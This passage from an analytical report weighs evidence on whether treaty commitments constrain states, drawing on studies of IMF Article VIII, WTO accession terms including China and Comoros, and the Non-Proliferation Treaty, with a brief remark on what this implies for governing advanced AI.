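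The year of signature is the worst year to rely on, because the IMF generally did not accept a signature from a state that still had restrictions. The correlation may therefore largely reflect this entry condition and provide little evidence about whether signers were better disposed in later years. If some states removed their restrictions to sign, the model would even count an effect of the condition as selection.

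### Where the 27 points went

Von Stein's model differs from Simmons's in several ways besides correcting for selection. Simmons and Hopkins changed these features separately to see how much each mattered. The table shows the estimated effect of the promise on a state one year after its last restriction.

| Model | Reduction in the probability of restrictions, in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
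|---|---|---|
| Simmons's logit model | 26 | 20 to 32 |
| The same with a probit model | 22 | 17 to 27 |
| Simmons's model with von Stein's controls for time | 12 | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's model without the selection correction | 16 | 3 to 31 |
| Von Stein's model with the selection correction | 13 | −4 to 29 |

Von Stein's correction for selection requires a probit model, which is similar to a logit model but uses a slightly different curve. Switching from logit to probit alone lowers the estimate by 4 points. The correction itself lowers it by about as much, from 16.4 to 12.9.

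The largest drop comes from how the models handle time. A state that restricted payments last year will probably do so again this year, whatever it has signed, so both models have to account for past restrictions. Simmons used a smooth curve based on the number of years since the last restriction. Von Stein mainly adjusted separately for whether a state had restricted payments in each of the previous two years. With Von Stein's adjustments, Simmons's model gives almost the same estimate as the full selection model.

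This supports Simmons and Hopkins's claim that selection bias does not explain most of the gap, but it does not restore the 27-point estimate. Von Stein had a good reason for handling time as she did. The standard routine for fitting the curve divides it at three points, and in these data two of them fell on zero because so many observations came from states that had only just restricted payments. Simmons and Hopkins do not object to her way of handling time. If it is the better one, the original estimate was probably too high for a reason unrelated to selection.

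Even the lower estimate implies a large effect. By Simmons and Hopkins's figures, a state that last restricted payments a year ago has a 24 percent chance of doing so again if it has not signed and an 11 percent chance if it has.

The two sides also estimated effects on different states. Von Stein estimated what signing would have done to the average non-signer. When Simmons and Hopkins used her model to estimate what it did for the average signer, the effect in the year after a restriction rose from 10 points to 14, though the intervals overlap. The estimate for non-signers is the better guide to what would happen if an international body persuaded outsiders to join, because the estimate for signers measures what a promise has done for existing members.

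### Matching signers with similar states

Simmons and Hopkins prefer matching. For each state that signed, the researcher finds one that did not sign but looked the same beforehand, and compares what the two did next.

They divided the data into six-year windows. In 66 of these, a state signed for the first time in the fifth year, and another 1,634 windows supplied possible comparisons. For each window they estimated a propensity score, which is the probability that the state would sign, given its characteristics. The average was 43 percent for the signers and 2 percent for the comparison windows, so most non-signers were too different from the signers to be compared with them.

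They then paired each signer with a non-signer that had a similar propensity score and had restricted payments in exactly as many of the first four years. They also tried to measure the "political will" that von Stein thought was unobservable. A government determined to open its economy should show it in other ways, so they included whether it allowed capital to flow freely, whether it belonged to GATT or the WTO, and how democratic it was. States that allowed free capital flows signed Article VIII at about five times the rate of others.

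Some data were missing, so Simmons and Hopkins filled the gaps in five different ways and matched each version separately. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 signers had a suitable match. In the year of signing, signers were 17.7 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a 95 percent interval from −0.7 to 35.6. In the following year the difference was 24.2 points, with an interval from 3.9 to 43.1. They consider this close to the 2000 estimate, but von Stein's 13 points is also well within the interval.

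Matching does not require the bell-shaped pattern, but it needs an equally strong assumption. It assumes that, among states that look alike on everything measured, nothing else that affects restrictions also affects which ones sign. Simmons and Hopkins accept this but argue that the assumption is at least concrete, since someone who knows the countries can go through the list of matched pairs and look for differences that the data missed.

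The most worrying difference could arise between the fourth year and the fifth. In the matched data that Simmons and Hopkins present in detail, 66 percent of the signers still had restrictions in the year before they signed. Many of them must have removed these at about the time they signed. Some may have done so to meet the IMF's entry condition. Others may have had a new finance minister who decided to open the economy and treated signing as part of the plan, and they would have removed the restrictions even without the condition. Either kind of state would look exactly like its match for four years and then differ from it in the fifth.

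Matching on past restrictions also hides any effect the treaty had before states signed. If a state freed its payments in the second year in order to qualify, the method pairs it with a non-signer that had restrictions for just as long, so the estimate leaves out the early reform. Another 19 to 24 signers had no match and were left out entirely. Because non-signers usually had restrictions, these signers probably include many that had reformed well before they signed, and the argument over anticipatory compliance is mainly about such states.

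### Measuring what was unmeasured

Grieco and colleagues later tried to account for changes in the party in power, which they argued models of treaty compliance had ignored. They also used matching, with a genetic algorithm that tries many ways of weighting the variables and keeps those that make signers and non-signers most alike. They found that a shift from right to left weakened the effect of Article VIII without eliminating it. This makes it harder to argue that signers kept payments open only because the same kind of government stayed in office. But the result, like that of any matching study, depends on the assumption that nothing unmeasured separates the two groups.

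*Guest Post by Yon Lupu* describes a more ambitious approach from a 2013 article. Political scientists often estimate the views of members of the United States Congress from their votes. They place members who usually vote together close to each other on a map, then use the map to predict how each will vote on a new bill. Lupu treated a state's decisions to join or not join treaties as if they were votes. A state's record shows which kinds of treaty it tends to favour, so it can be used to estimate how likely the state was to join any particular treaty. If two states each had an 80 percent chance of joining and only one did, comparing them is much fairer than comparing all members with all outsiders.

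Lupu applied the method to three human rights treaties and found an apparent effect for one of them. The method would also suit economic commitments. In *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?*, Lupu (2016) found that economic factors, especially trade, most clearly predicted which treaties states prefer to join. That fits Simmons's finding that trade-dependent states signed Article VIII sooner.

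A state's treaty record should reflect attitudes that last for decades. It will be slow to reflect a sudden change, such as a new finance minister who opens the economy and signs within the year. It also measures willingness to join treaties, which can differ from willingness to comply, since a government may join many treaties because it expects little burden from any of them.

### How often the usual methods find effects that are not there

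None of these studies shows how well its method works when the right answer is known. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) tested this with a kind of placebo in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* They added membership of GATT or the WTO as a variable to 94 statistical models from 16 published studies of outcomes such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. Membership should have had little or nothing to do with these outcomes.

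They counted a result as significant if it would arise by chance no more than 10 percent of the time, so chance alone should have produced an effect in about nine of the 94 models, but about a third showed one. Since trade might influence some of these outcomes in unforeseen ways, they repeated the test with a treaty on trade in endangered species. Membership of that treaty appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1 percent and the probability of political instability by 43 percent.

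Chaudoin and colleagues then applied the standard remedies. Country effects adjust for anything constant about a state, and year effects adjust for anything that affects all states in a given year. Country trends allow each state its own steady rise or fall. The table shows how often the irrelevant membership still appeared to have an effect.

| Method | GATT or WTO | Endangered species treaty |
|---|---|---|
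| Original models | 34% | 27% |
| Country effects | 29% | 36% |
| Matching | 31% | 22% |
| Country trends | 17% | 26% |
| Country and year effects | 20% | 25% |

Every figure is well above 10 percent. In the GATT and WTO test, matching removed fourteen of the false results but created twelve new ones. Pairs that were more alike on the measured variables did not produce fewer errors. Correcting for one hidden cause can make an estimate worse if another remains, because the two may have been partly cancelling each other.

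This does not mean that a third of all findings about treaties are wrong. The 94 models came from only 16 studies, and nine of those produced no false results in the original models. Chaudoin and colleagues also matched on the variables the original researchers had chosen to explain outcomes such as torture or literacy. Simmons and Hopkins chose theirs partly to explain who signs Article VIII, so their matching should work better. But most of the 16 studies had nothing to do with joining treaties, and Chaudoin and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse in studies that do.

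*Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Campos, Larch and colleagues, found a similar spread in research on trade. The 2,547 estimates it covers vary widely in size, in statistical significance and even in whether the effect is positive.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Chaudoin and colleagues recommend sensitivity tests, which estimate how strong hidden selection would have to be, compared with selection on the measured variables, to reduce the treaty's apparent effect to zero. These tests do not remove the hidden selection.

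A simplified calculation shows how much of the matched estimate of 24.2 points a hidden decision could explain. Suppose that some governments had already decided to open their economies, and that this decision lowers the probability of restrictions by 40 points. If 80 percent of signers but only 20 percent of their matches had made the decision, it would account for 24 points (0.6 × 40), almost the whole estimate. If the shares were 60 and 40 percent, it would account for only 8 points, and a sizeable effect would remain.

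Judging whether 80 and 20 percent are plausible requires knowledge about governments that the test does not provide. Chaudoin and colleagues stress that the result depends on which measured variables the researcher uses for comparison. If the chosen variable hardly affects signing, a hidden cause would have to be many times stronger than that variable to matter, so almost any finding looks safe. The fair comparison for Article VIII is probably free capital flows, which were associated with a fivefold difference in the rate of signing. A government's private decision to open its economy could plausibly have had at least as strong an effect.

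### What would identify the effect

Both sides accept that there was selection. The evidence for constraint is weaker but fairly consistent. In nearly every model, including von Stein's, a promise reduces restrictions in the first year or so after a state lifts them, usually by 10 to 25 points. It seems more likely than not that some of this effect is real. Its size is much less certain, because no study has ruled out the possibility that a change of policy led governments both to sign and to stop restricting payments.

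Ruling it out would require a reason to sign that is unrelated to a government's plans for payments. Chaudoin and colleagues think such reasons are very unlikely to exist for treaties, because largely the same people decide whether to join and whether to comply. One imperfect candidate from the IMF's history is the wish to avoid surveillance. Until 1977, a government that accepted Article VIII could avoid the IMF's multilateral surveillance, while members under Article XIV had to go through wide-ranging and sometimes intrusive reviews. The IMF then made surveillance compulsory for all members. Simmons reports that this change drastically reduced the probability of signing among countries that had joined the IMF by 1980.

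Some of the earlier signers may therefore have signed mainly to escape the reviews. If even they restricted payments less than similar non-signers, a prior wish to open the economy would not easily explain the difference. The comparison would still be difficult because escaping the reviews may itself have changed how governments behaved, and the 1970s also brought the end of fixed exchange rates and a steep rise in oil prices.

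Even if that comparison worked, it would measure the effect of the promise, not of the entry condition. The IMF's reluctance to accept signatures from states with restrictions could have changed conduct only before signature, and these studies either use matching to remove differences in conduct from that period or leave open what caused them. Isolating the condition's effect would require comparing similar applicants that faced different terms of entry.

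## Did demanding WTO accession terms change policy?

World trade offers something close to that comparison, because states entered the same system on very different terms. Until the end of 1994, a former colony of a GATT member could join by notification, sponsored by the former colonial power. More than sixty former colonies and territories joined this way without promising any reform. Other developing countries had to negotiate, but often did little more than agree not to raise their tariffs above a ceiling, frequently 50 percent or more. States that have joined since the WTO replaced GATT in 1995 have had to satisfy a working party, a group of members that questions the applicant about its laws and must agree unanimously before the applicant can join. *Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 40 commitments per new member and 9.3 years between application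 and entry.

If harder terms bring more change, the states that negotiated with the WTO should have changed their tariffs and laws more than the former colonies did, and more than they would have anyway. Most researchers have measured trade or growth instead, which is only an indirect test. A new member that changes none of its policies may still export more because other members lower their barriers. Growth also depends on wars, harvests and oil prices.

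### Membership and trade

The debate began with a finding that membership hardly affected trade. *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?* (Rose 2002, final version 2004) used data on 178 trading partners from 1948 to 1999. Rose used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and the distance between them. He added other influences, such as a common language or border, and then checked whether two members traded more than the model predicted.

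Demanding accession terms did not change policy. *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the WTO's estimated effect on trade was slightly negative but statistically insignificant. The method could detect large effects, since it showed that special tariff preferences for developing countries roughly doubled trade.

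But Rose's main test counts a former colony that joined by notification the same as a state that spent ten years rewriting its laws. Subramanian and Wei replied in 2007 that the WTO had raised world trade by about 120 percent, but very unevenly. Industrial countries, which bargained more actively over tariffs, saw a large increase. Trade between two countries was greater when both had liberalized than when only one had. Developing countries that joined after the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, traded about 30 percent more than those that had joined earlier.

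Some of Rose's result may also come from how he classified states. Many colonies already had rights and obligations under GATT before they formally joined, so counting them as outsiders makes the gap between members and non-members look smaller. Chang and Lee (2007), in *The WTO Trade Effect*, used matching instead of the gravity equation and found that membership did increase trade.

In *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, Allee and Scalera (2012) tested the role of entry terms more directly. They divided members into three groups: early joiners, states that joined automatically after independence, and states that went through rigorous accession. They followed these groups from 1950 to 2006 and found that trade gains were associated with rigorous accession. They argue that states gain more from membership when they have to change more to get it.

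That pattern has exceptions. The UK government's *Valuing the impact of the World Trade Organization* found that membership lowered trade costs for most members but not for 21 percent of them, largely former communist countries and very small states. Many former communist countries joined after 1995 and faced the demanding terms, so they should be among the clearest successes if those terms reliably opened economies to trade.

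### Membership and growth

In *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, Tang and Wei (2008) studied growth and investment in developing countries that joined between 1990 and 2001. Eighteen were former colonies that joined by notification, and 25 had to negotiate. Among those with enough data, 18 of the 25 negotiators grew faster in the first years after entry than in the eight years before, compared with 8 of 17 former colonies. By the third year after entry, investment as a share of GDP had risen, relative to other developing countries, by about 18 percent for the negotiators and about 3 percent for the former colonies. Tang and Wei estimate that roughly five years of faster growth left the negotiators' economies 20 percent larger.

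This comparison has an advantage over the IMF studies. Governments chose whether to accept Article VIII, but colonial history determined which of them could enter GATT by notification, and almost all that could did so. The only exceptions were Cambodia and Algeria, because neither wanted to ask France to sponsor it. Cambodia later had to answer 460 questions and pass 85 laws to join the WTO.

But countries with different colonial histories also differ in other ways. Fourteen of the 25 countries that negotiated entry were moving from communism to a market economy. Tang and Wei point out that these countries joined an average of 8.7 years after their change of regime, which seems late for a simple rebound to explain their growth. The other 11 also grew faster in the first two years after entry, though by less.

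In *WTO accession and growth*, WTO and IMF economists Brotto, Jakubik and Piermartini (2021) extended the analysis to 32 countries that had joined under WTO rules. They estimated that entry left these economies about 30 percent larger, a bigger effect than the earlier estimate. In 2024, Brotto and colleagues extended the analysis again, to 150 economies between 1951 and 2019. The table gives average annual growth per person, in percent, over five-year periods in their data.

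| Route into the system | Before application | After application | Before entry | After entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, since 1995 | −2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| GATT, negotiated | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| GATT, former colonies | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Around the date of entry, growth rose by about 0.7 percentage points both for the WTO entrants and for the former colonies, which had made no commitments. The WTO entrants stand out only around the date of application, when their growth rose by more than 5 percentage points. But their economies had been shrinking by 2 percent a year before they applied. Many were former communist countries whose output had collapsed in the early 1990s, and some recovery was likely whether or not they applied.

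Brotto and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the negotiations. They measured each applicant's progress by the share of the working party's questions it had answered so far. After adjusting for investment, trade and differences between countries and years, they estimate that negotiating raised growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, though the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimated effect was 2.1 points for states with longer negotiations and 0.5 for those with shorter ones, which would fit the idea that harder terms have a larger effect. Tang and Wei, however, found no significant relationship between the length of negotiations and growth.

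A less prominent result also weakens the case for harder terms. Brotto and colleagues ran a similar test on states that joined under GATT and estimated that growth was 1.3 points faster between application and entry. That is nearly as large as the WTO effect, although GATT required much less.

Their attempt to rule out other causes does not deal with the recovery from communism either. They predict each applicant's progress from that of another applicant, such as its nearest neighbour. This works only if the neighbour's progress is linked to the applicant's growth solely through the applicant's own progress. But neighbouring countries that leave communism at the same time are likely to recover at similar times too.

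### Changes in laws and tariffs

There is less evidence on policy, but it is more relevant. By Brotto and colleagues' count, the 36 states that had joined under WTO rules by 2023 passed 4,905 laws to comply, an average of 136 each. States that joined after 2000 passed an average of 185, compared with 68 for earlier entrants, and made about twice as many commitments.

The averages hide large differences between states that made similar numbers of commitments.

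| State | Year of entry | Questions answered | Commitments | Laws passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2012 | 2,566 | 163 | 529 |
| China | 2001 | 3,029 | 82 | 441 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2005 | 1,218 | 59 | 95 |
| Seychelles | 2015 | 1,043 | 40 | 287 |
| Cambodia | 2004 | 460 | 29 | 85 |
| Nepal | 2004 | 466 | 25 | 24 |

Seychelles passed three times as many laws as Saudi Arabia with two-thirds as many commitments, but it did not necessarily change its policy three times as much, since one country may put into a single act what another spreads over ten. Commitments are also hard to count. Tang and Wei found 147 for China, while Brotto and colleagues counted 82.

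It is also unclear how many of these laws accession caused. Some would have passed anyway, and nobody has a matching count for former colonies that joined without negotiating. But under the demanding terms, the WTO was not simply admitting states whose laws were already in order, because a state that complied with WTO rules would not have needed to pass a hundred laws to meet them.

Brotto and colleagues also compared progress in the negotiations with separate measures of reform. Applicants that had answered more of the questions had reformed trade, finance and product markets further, and had better regulation. There was no such pattern for labour markets or other aspects of governance. We would expect this if members' questions were driving the changes, because labour law is mostly outside the WTO's scope. But a government opening its economy for its own reasons might also start with trade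 and finance.

Tariffs would be the best test, since they are easy to measure and central to what the WTO does, but the data are poor. Brotto and colleagues tried to include tariffs but found figures for only about a quarter of their sample, and most of the years before entry were missing. Allee and Scalera's *Description of Variables in the Dataset* (2012) includes the change in each state's average tariff between the year it applied and the year after it joined. They recorded this only for states that went through rigorous accession, so we cannot use it to tell whether those states cut tariffs more than states with easier terms.

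In a companion paper, Rose compared members with non-members on more than 60 measures of trade policy. Almost none of the measures differed clearly between the two groups. This is good evidence that membership alone did not make states liberalize. It is weaker evidence about the effect of demanding terms, because most of the members in the data had joined when GATT required little of new members.

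Tang and Wei asked whether commitments matter more where government is weak. They studied 15 states that had joined the WTO since 1995 and rated each on its rule of law and the burden of its regulations. More commitments were associated with faster growth mainly in the badly governed states. Among the well-governed ones, Jordan and Lithuania made the most commitments but improved less than Latvia, Panama and Estonia, which made the fewest. Tang and Wei conclude that outside commitments can partly substitute for good government. This is plausible, since weak governments would find reform hardest to carry out alone. But only five states combined poor governance with many commitments, so one or two unusual economies could have produced the result.

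### China before and after 2001

China is a useful case because members changed their terms while it was waiting to join. It applied to rejoin GATT in 1986. Members at first asked for moderate reforms within a state-controlled economy. The talks advanced quickly until members suspended them after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. When talks resumed in 1992, members asked for significant changes to trade policy and regulation, and China did not join the WTO until 2001.

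China did much of its opening to trade before it joined the WTO in 2001. Its average tariff fell from above 40 percent in the early 1990s to about 15 percent by 2001 and about 10 percent by 2005. Its trade grew from 25 percent of GDP when it applied to 43 percent when it joined. A study that began in 2001 would miss most of this change.

China may have made the early cuts in anticipation of the accession terms, but its leaders also had their own reasons. In 1992, the year the talks resumed, the Communist Party adopted a "socialist market economy" as its goal. According to *WTO Accession and Performance of Chinese Manufacturing Firms* (Brandt, van Biesebroeck and colleagues), policymakers argued that joining the WTO and cutting tariffs would benefit the domestic economy. The leadership's plans and the WTO members' demands became more ambitious at about the same time, so the dates alone cannot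 show which led to the cuts.

Other changes are easier to connect with entry. Brandt and colleagues found that tariffs varied widely between industries before China joined, then converged to a low and almost uniform level afterward. Entry may therefore have mattered most for industries that had kept their protection through the 1990s. Existing members were also particularly worried about China's state-owned companies, so China made promises about them that went beyond those of other members. China is less likely to have already planned restrictions that most of its competitors did not face.

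The clearest example of accession terms constraining policy came after entry. China gave domestic makers of integrated circuits a rebate on value-added tax. In 2004 the United States complained to the WTO that this violated China's terms of accession, and China agreed to stop. This is evidence of constraint because China gave up a policy it had preferred after a complaint based on a specific promise. The case also shows that China either had not brought all its policies into line by the time it joined or had departed from its promises afterwards.

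*Taking Another Look at Policy Research on China's Accession*, a 2019 World Bank paper, estimates that joining the WTO raised the growth of China's exports by at most 6 percentage points between 1997 and 2005. Comparing the four years before entry with the four years after would suggest a larger effect, because the Asian financial crisis and the American dot-com crash had held exports back before 2001 and they grew faster once those shocks had passed.

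China's harder terms also delayed the trade gains from membership. Davis and Wilf, in *Joining the Club* (2017), estimate that if China had joined in 1989, its trade by 2001 might have been more than double its actual level. The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from the average gains of other members. Still, a body that holds out for more reform gives up whatever earlier membership would have achieved.

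### Rice in Comoros

China had a huge market to offer and could bargain over its terms. Comoros, a small and poor island state in the Indian Ocean, had much less leverage. When it applied to the WTO, the state company ONICOR had a monopoly on importing rice.

Members of the working party on Comoros's accession asked about the country's rice monopoly in their first round of questions. The government was reluctant to change it, and members kept asking over several more rounds. In June 2023 a presidential decree ended the monopoly and let other firms import and sell rice. Comoros joined the WTO in 2024.

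This is fairly strong evidence that an entry condition changed a policy, because the government had at first defended the monopoly, members repeatedly asked about it, and the change came before entry. Evidence from inside the government would make the case stronger, since a decree on rice could also have had domestic causes, such as shortages or the company's finances.

Comoros also agreed to replace several internal taxes with a value-added tax, and in December 2023 it confirmed that it would do so after joining. Members could no longer delay its entry once it had joined, so comparing what happens to the tax with what happened to the rice monopoly would help separate the effect of a condition from the effect of a promise.

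The evidence from Viet Nam is more ambiguous. In 2003 members urged it to simplify its rules on foreign investment and apply them uniformly. The government replied that it had already issued several decrees on the subject and was considering a single law for domestic and foreign firms. A year later it said it would submit the law to the National Assembly in 2006. The assembly passed it in 2005, and Viet Nam joined in 2007. Members' questions may have brought the law forward and influenced its details, but the government seems to have been already moving toward such a law.

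Brotto and colleagues present both countries as examples of questions leading to reforms. The Comoros case supports that claim better, because the Comorian government at first resisted reform, which is some evidence that it would not have reformed without the questions.

### Who faced the harder terms

States did not receive demanding terms at random. Governments that already wanted to reform may have been more willing to accept a long list of commitments, which would reintroduce selection bias.

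Tang and Wei tried to deal with this problem by separating the date of application from the date of entry. If reform-minded governments simply chose to apply, growth should rise after application but not again around entry. They found that growth rose after application, faded, and then rose again as entry approached. Applicants also have little control over when they get in. Mexico was the last member of China's working party to reach an agreement with China, so China's entry date depended partly on Mexico. This makes it less likely that governments timed their entry to coincide with a boom. But policy may not have caused the second rise, since investors might have been responding to the prospect of better access to foreign markets.

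Of 34 states that joined the WTO, only 12 had the same chief executive at entry as at application, so a single reforming leader cannot explain most accessions. But a commitment to reform can outlast a leader, especially where several parties share it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were also preparing to join the EU, which required many similar changes. Brotto and colleagues got almost the same growth estimate when they left out five countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007. That result does not show which organization changed policy in those five.

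The sceptical account predicts that states which already trade freely will join first. Davis and Wilf tested this on 144 potential members between 1948 and 2014 by measuring how long each took to apply. Countries that traded more relative to the size of their economies applied sooner in a simple model, but the relationship was no longer significant once the model controlled for political ties. Democracies, states with more allies among the members, and states that voted more like the United States at the United Nations applied sooner. A state in the top quarter for similarity to American votes was about 23 percentage points more likely to have applied in its first year of eligibility than one in the bottom quarter.

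Politics also influenced the terms. Applicants that voted more like the United States had shorter negotiations, cut their tariffs less and made fewer commitments. South Korea, an American ally, still had high tariffs and export subsidies when it joined in 1967, after three working party meetings. The United States had dropped its demands on cars. Poland joined the same year without giving up central planning. It promised to increase its imports from members each year. The United States hoped at the time to draw Poland away from the Soviet Union. Iran applied in 1996, and members took nine years to set up a working party. They did so as an incentive in talks over Iran's nuclear programme.

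These findings weaken the claim that the trade system mainly selected states that were already liberal. They don't rule out selection, because the share of trade in an economy is a poor measure of a government's intentions. A small island with high tariffs may still trade a lot because it produces little of what it needs.

Members' reasons for being strict also affect how to read comparisons between strict and lenient terms. If members were strict with some applicants for reasons unrelated to reform, then willingness to reform explains less of the difference between the two groups. But states friendly with members may also receive more aid and investment from them, which could affect both their growth and their policies. Members also ask more questions of states whose laws are further from WTO rules, so the states with the harshest terms usually have the most left to change. Even if every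 applicant did exactly what members asked, the number of reforms each made would depend on how far its laws were from WTO rules as well as on how much pressure it faced.

### Whether the changes lasted

Members can enforce accession commitments through the WTO's dispute settlement procedure, as the United States did over integrated circuits. These commitments are therefore more likely to last than loan conditions, which lose much of their force once the borrower has the money. But the procedure exposes a broken commitment only when another member cares enough to complain. A small state could quietly restore a rice monopoly without costing any exporter enough to justify a case.

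Tang and Wei looked for a record of which commitments states had kept and found none. The WTO publishes regular reviews of members' trade policies, but WTO staff told them that these were not a checklist of commitments met and broken. Growth is a poor substitute for such a record because an economy can stay larger after a government reverses a reform, or do badly for other reasons while a reform survives.

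The evidence that applicants changed policy before entry is therefore stronger than the evidence that the changes lasted. Applicants passed a great many laws, and the government of Comoros gave up a policy it had defended. Demanding terms probably caused some of this, but it is uncertain how much, and how much more they achieved than milder terms would have.

Researchers could learn much more from the working parties' documents, which record what members asked and when. For each applicant, they could compare tariffs on products that members asked about with tariffs on similar products that nobody mentioned. A government's general enthusiasm for trade should lower both. If tariffs fell only on the products members asked about, and only after they asked, the condition would be the more likely cause. Members probably ask about the products they most want to sell, so the comparison products would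 need to be of similar value to exporters.

To learn whether the cuts lasted, researchers would have to follow the same tariffs for at least ten years after entry and through a change of government. They would need both the rate each state charges and the ceiling it has promised not to exceed. A state that charges 10 percent can raise the tariff fivefold without breaking its promise if its ceiling is 50 percent, but cannot raise it at all if its ceiling is 10 percent. If new governments often raised tariffs that were below their ceilings but seldom raised those already at the ceiling, despite similar pressure from domestic producers, the promise probably held them back.

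## Do commitments bind when security or repression is at stake?

A government that breaks a trade promise risks a complaint from another member, and one that restricts payments risks losing investors. These penalties can hold a government back because its gains from the breach are usually limited. But a government that thinks it needs nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, or torture to put down an uprising, may believe that its survival depends on breaking its promise. If governments come to see advanced AI in the same way, the evidence from money and trade may not apply to it.

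### Giving up nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other state must join without nuclear weapons, and 186 are members on those terms, according to the German foreign policy institute SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026). For a state that already has such weapons, few entry conditions could be more demanding. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined in 1991. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory and joined in 1994, in return for a Russian pledge to respect its borders. Russia has since broken that pledge, which gives other governments a reason to doubt promises made in return for disarming.

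Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up. By SWP's count, more than twenty states have considered acquiring them since the treaty took effect in 1970. Of these, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. The record is impressive, but governments also drop weapons plans because of cost, technical failure or a new ally's protection.

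Secrecy makes it even harder than usual to tell screening from constraint. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a government that joined reluctantly, or that regrets its predecessor's decision to join, has good reason to pretend it never wanted nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT, using Lupu's method of inferring a state's preferences from its record on other treaties. They then paired observations of members and non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In a given year, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members. Of thirteen earlier statistical studies, six had found less proliferation among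 members, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Hidden selection would have to be strong to produce this gap by itself. Suppose the treaty has no effect, governments that secretly want nuclear weapons pursue them in 20 percent of years, and other governments never do. The gap would appear if about 33 percent of non-members but only 6 percent of members wanted nuclear weapons. That is a big difference to remain after matching, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's sensitivity tests also suggest that a hidden cause would have to be large. But governments carefully hide their interest in nuclear weapons. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

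Secrecy also makes the outcome hard to measure. Researchers disagree about when some programmes began and ended, and there have been so few that reclassifying a handful can change a result. Inspections could bias the count in either direction, by exposing programmes that would have stayed secret elsewhere or by leading members to hide theirs more carefully.

### The role of the great powers

Even if the treaty leads members to pursue nuclear weapons less often, something other than their promise may restrain them. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that non-proliferation spread widely only because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce some states into complying. They could do this only if most other states complied voluntarily in exchange for the treaty's benefits.

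An invented example shows why both parts matter. Suppose the two superpowers are willing to put up to 50 units of effort into preventing proliferation, and coercing one state takes 5. If eight states need coercion, the total is 40 and enforcement is worthwhile. If thirty need it, the total is 150 and the superpowers give up. States that comply voluntarily may then stop complying, because they no longer expect anyone to restrain their rivals.

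Coe and Vaynman found evidence of collusion in the NPT's negotiation and enforcement. They also tested their theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Fuhrmann and Lupu reached a similar conclusion about the treaty, but the two accounts have different implications for a new agency. If Coe and Vaynman are right, copying the NPT's text without the great powers' cooperation would achieve little.

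In their theory, the superpowers punish states for staying out. If so, this pressure also restrains some non-members, and comparing members with non-members will miss that effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate could therefore understate the whole system's effect and overstate what a promise achieves without coercion.

Historians have questioned how steadily the superpowers cooperated on non-proliferation. In *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews introduced by Thomas Maddux, Leopoldo Nuti argues that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He puts more weight on Soviet fears about West Germany and on the two sides' growing ability to destroy each other. He writes that larger strategic aims took priority over non-proliferation when the two clashed. Hal Brands gives the example of Pakistan. President Carter's defence secretary said that the United States still objected to the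 country's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

Enforcement against members has also been uneven. Kaplow (2015) argues that states deciding whether to punish a violator consider its apparent intentions, which they judge partly by the other non-proliferation agreements it has joined. If so, joining several agreements may both show good intentions and win a state some leniency when it breaks one of them.

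### Members that cheated

Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons as members of the NPT. Iraq did some of its secret work next to buildings that inspectors visited. Under the usual safeguards, inspectors could visit only sites the government had declared, so they did not discover the extent of the programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but the NPT does not require members to accept it. States with nothing to hide can accept it most easily, which brings back the problem of selection.

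In North Korea, inspections worked better than enforcement. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded by exposing the country's violations, which allowed the United Nations to act and the United States to negotiate a deal in 1994. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. It is the only state to have left the treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no state has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This suggests that safeguards make it hard to complete a weapon in secret, though a determined government can make some progress toward one and then leave.

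Violations may also weaken other members' commitment. Kaplow (2014) argues that where states restrain themselves on the understanding that others will too, a body's compliance record affects later compliance, and finds strong support for this in data on nuclear violations. If this is right, admitting likely violators could lead some other members to break commitments they would otherwise have kept.

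The great powers are now less willing to work together. SWP reports that Russia and China have become more tolerant of proliferation by their partners, and that American policy has become less predictable. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, including facilities under IAEA safeguards where inspectors had found no sign that nuclear material was being diverted. The NPT's review conference failed that spring after Washington and Tehran could not agree on how to mention Iran. In November, Euronews reported that Iran's parliament was discussing whether to leave the treaty (*Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

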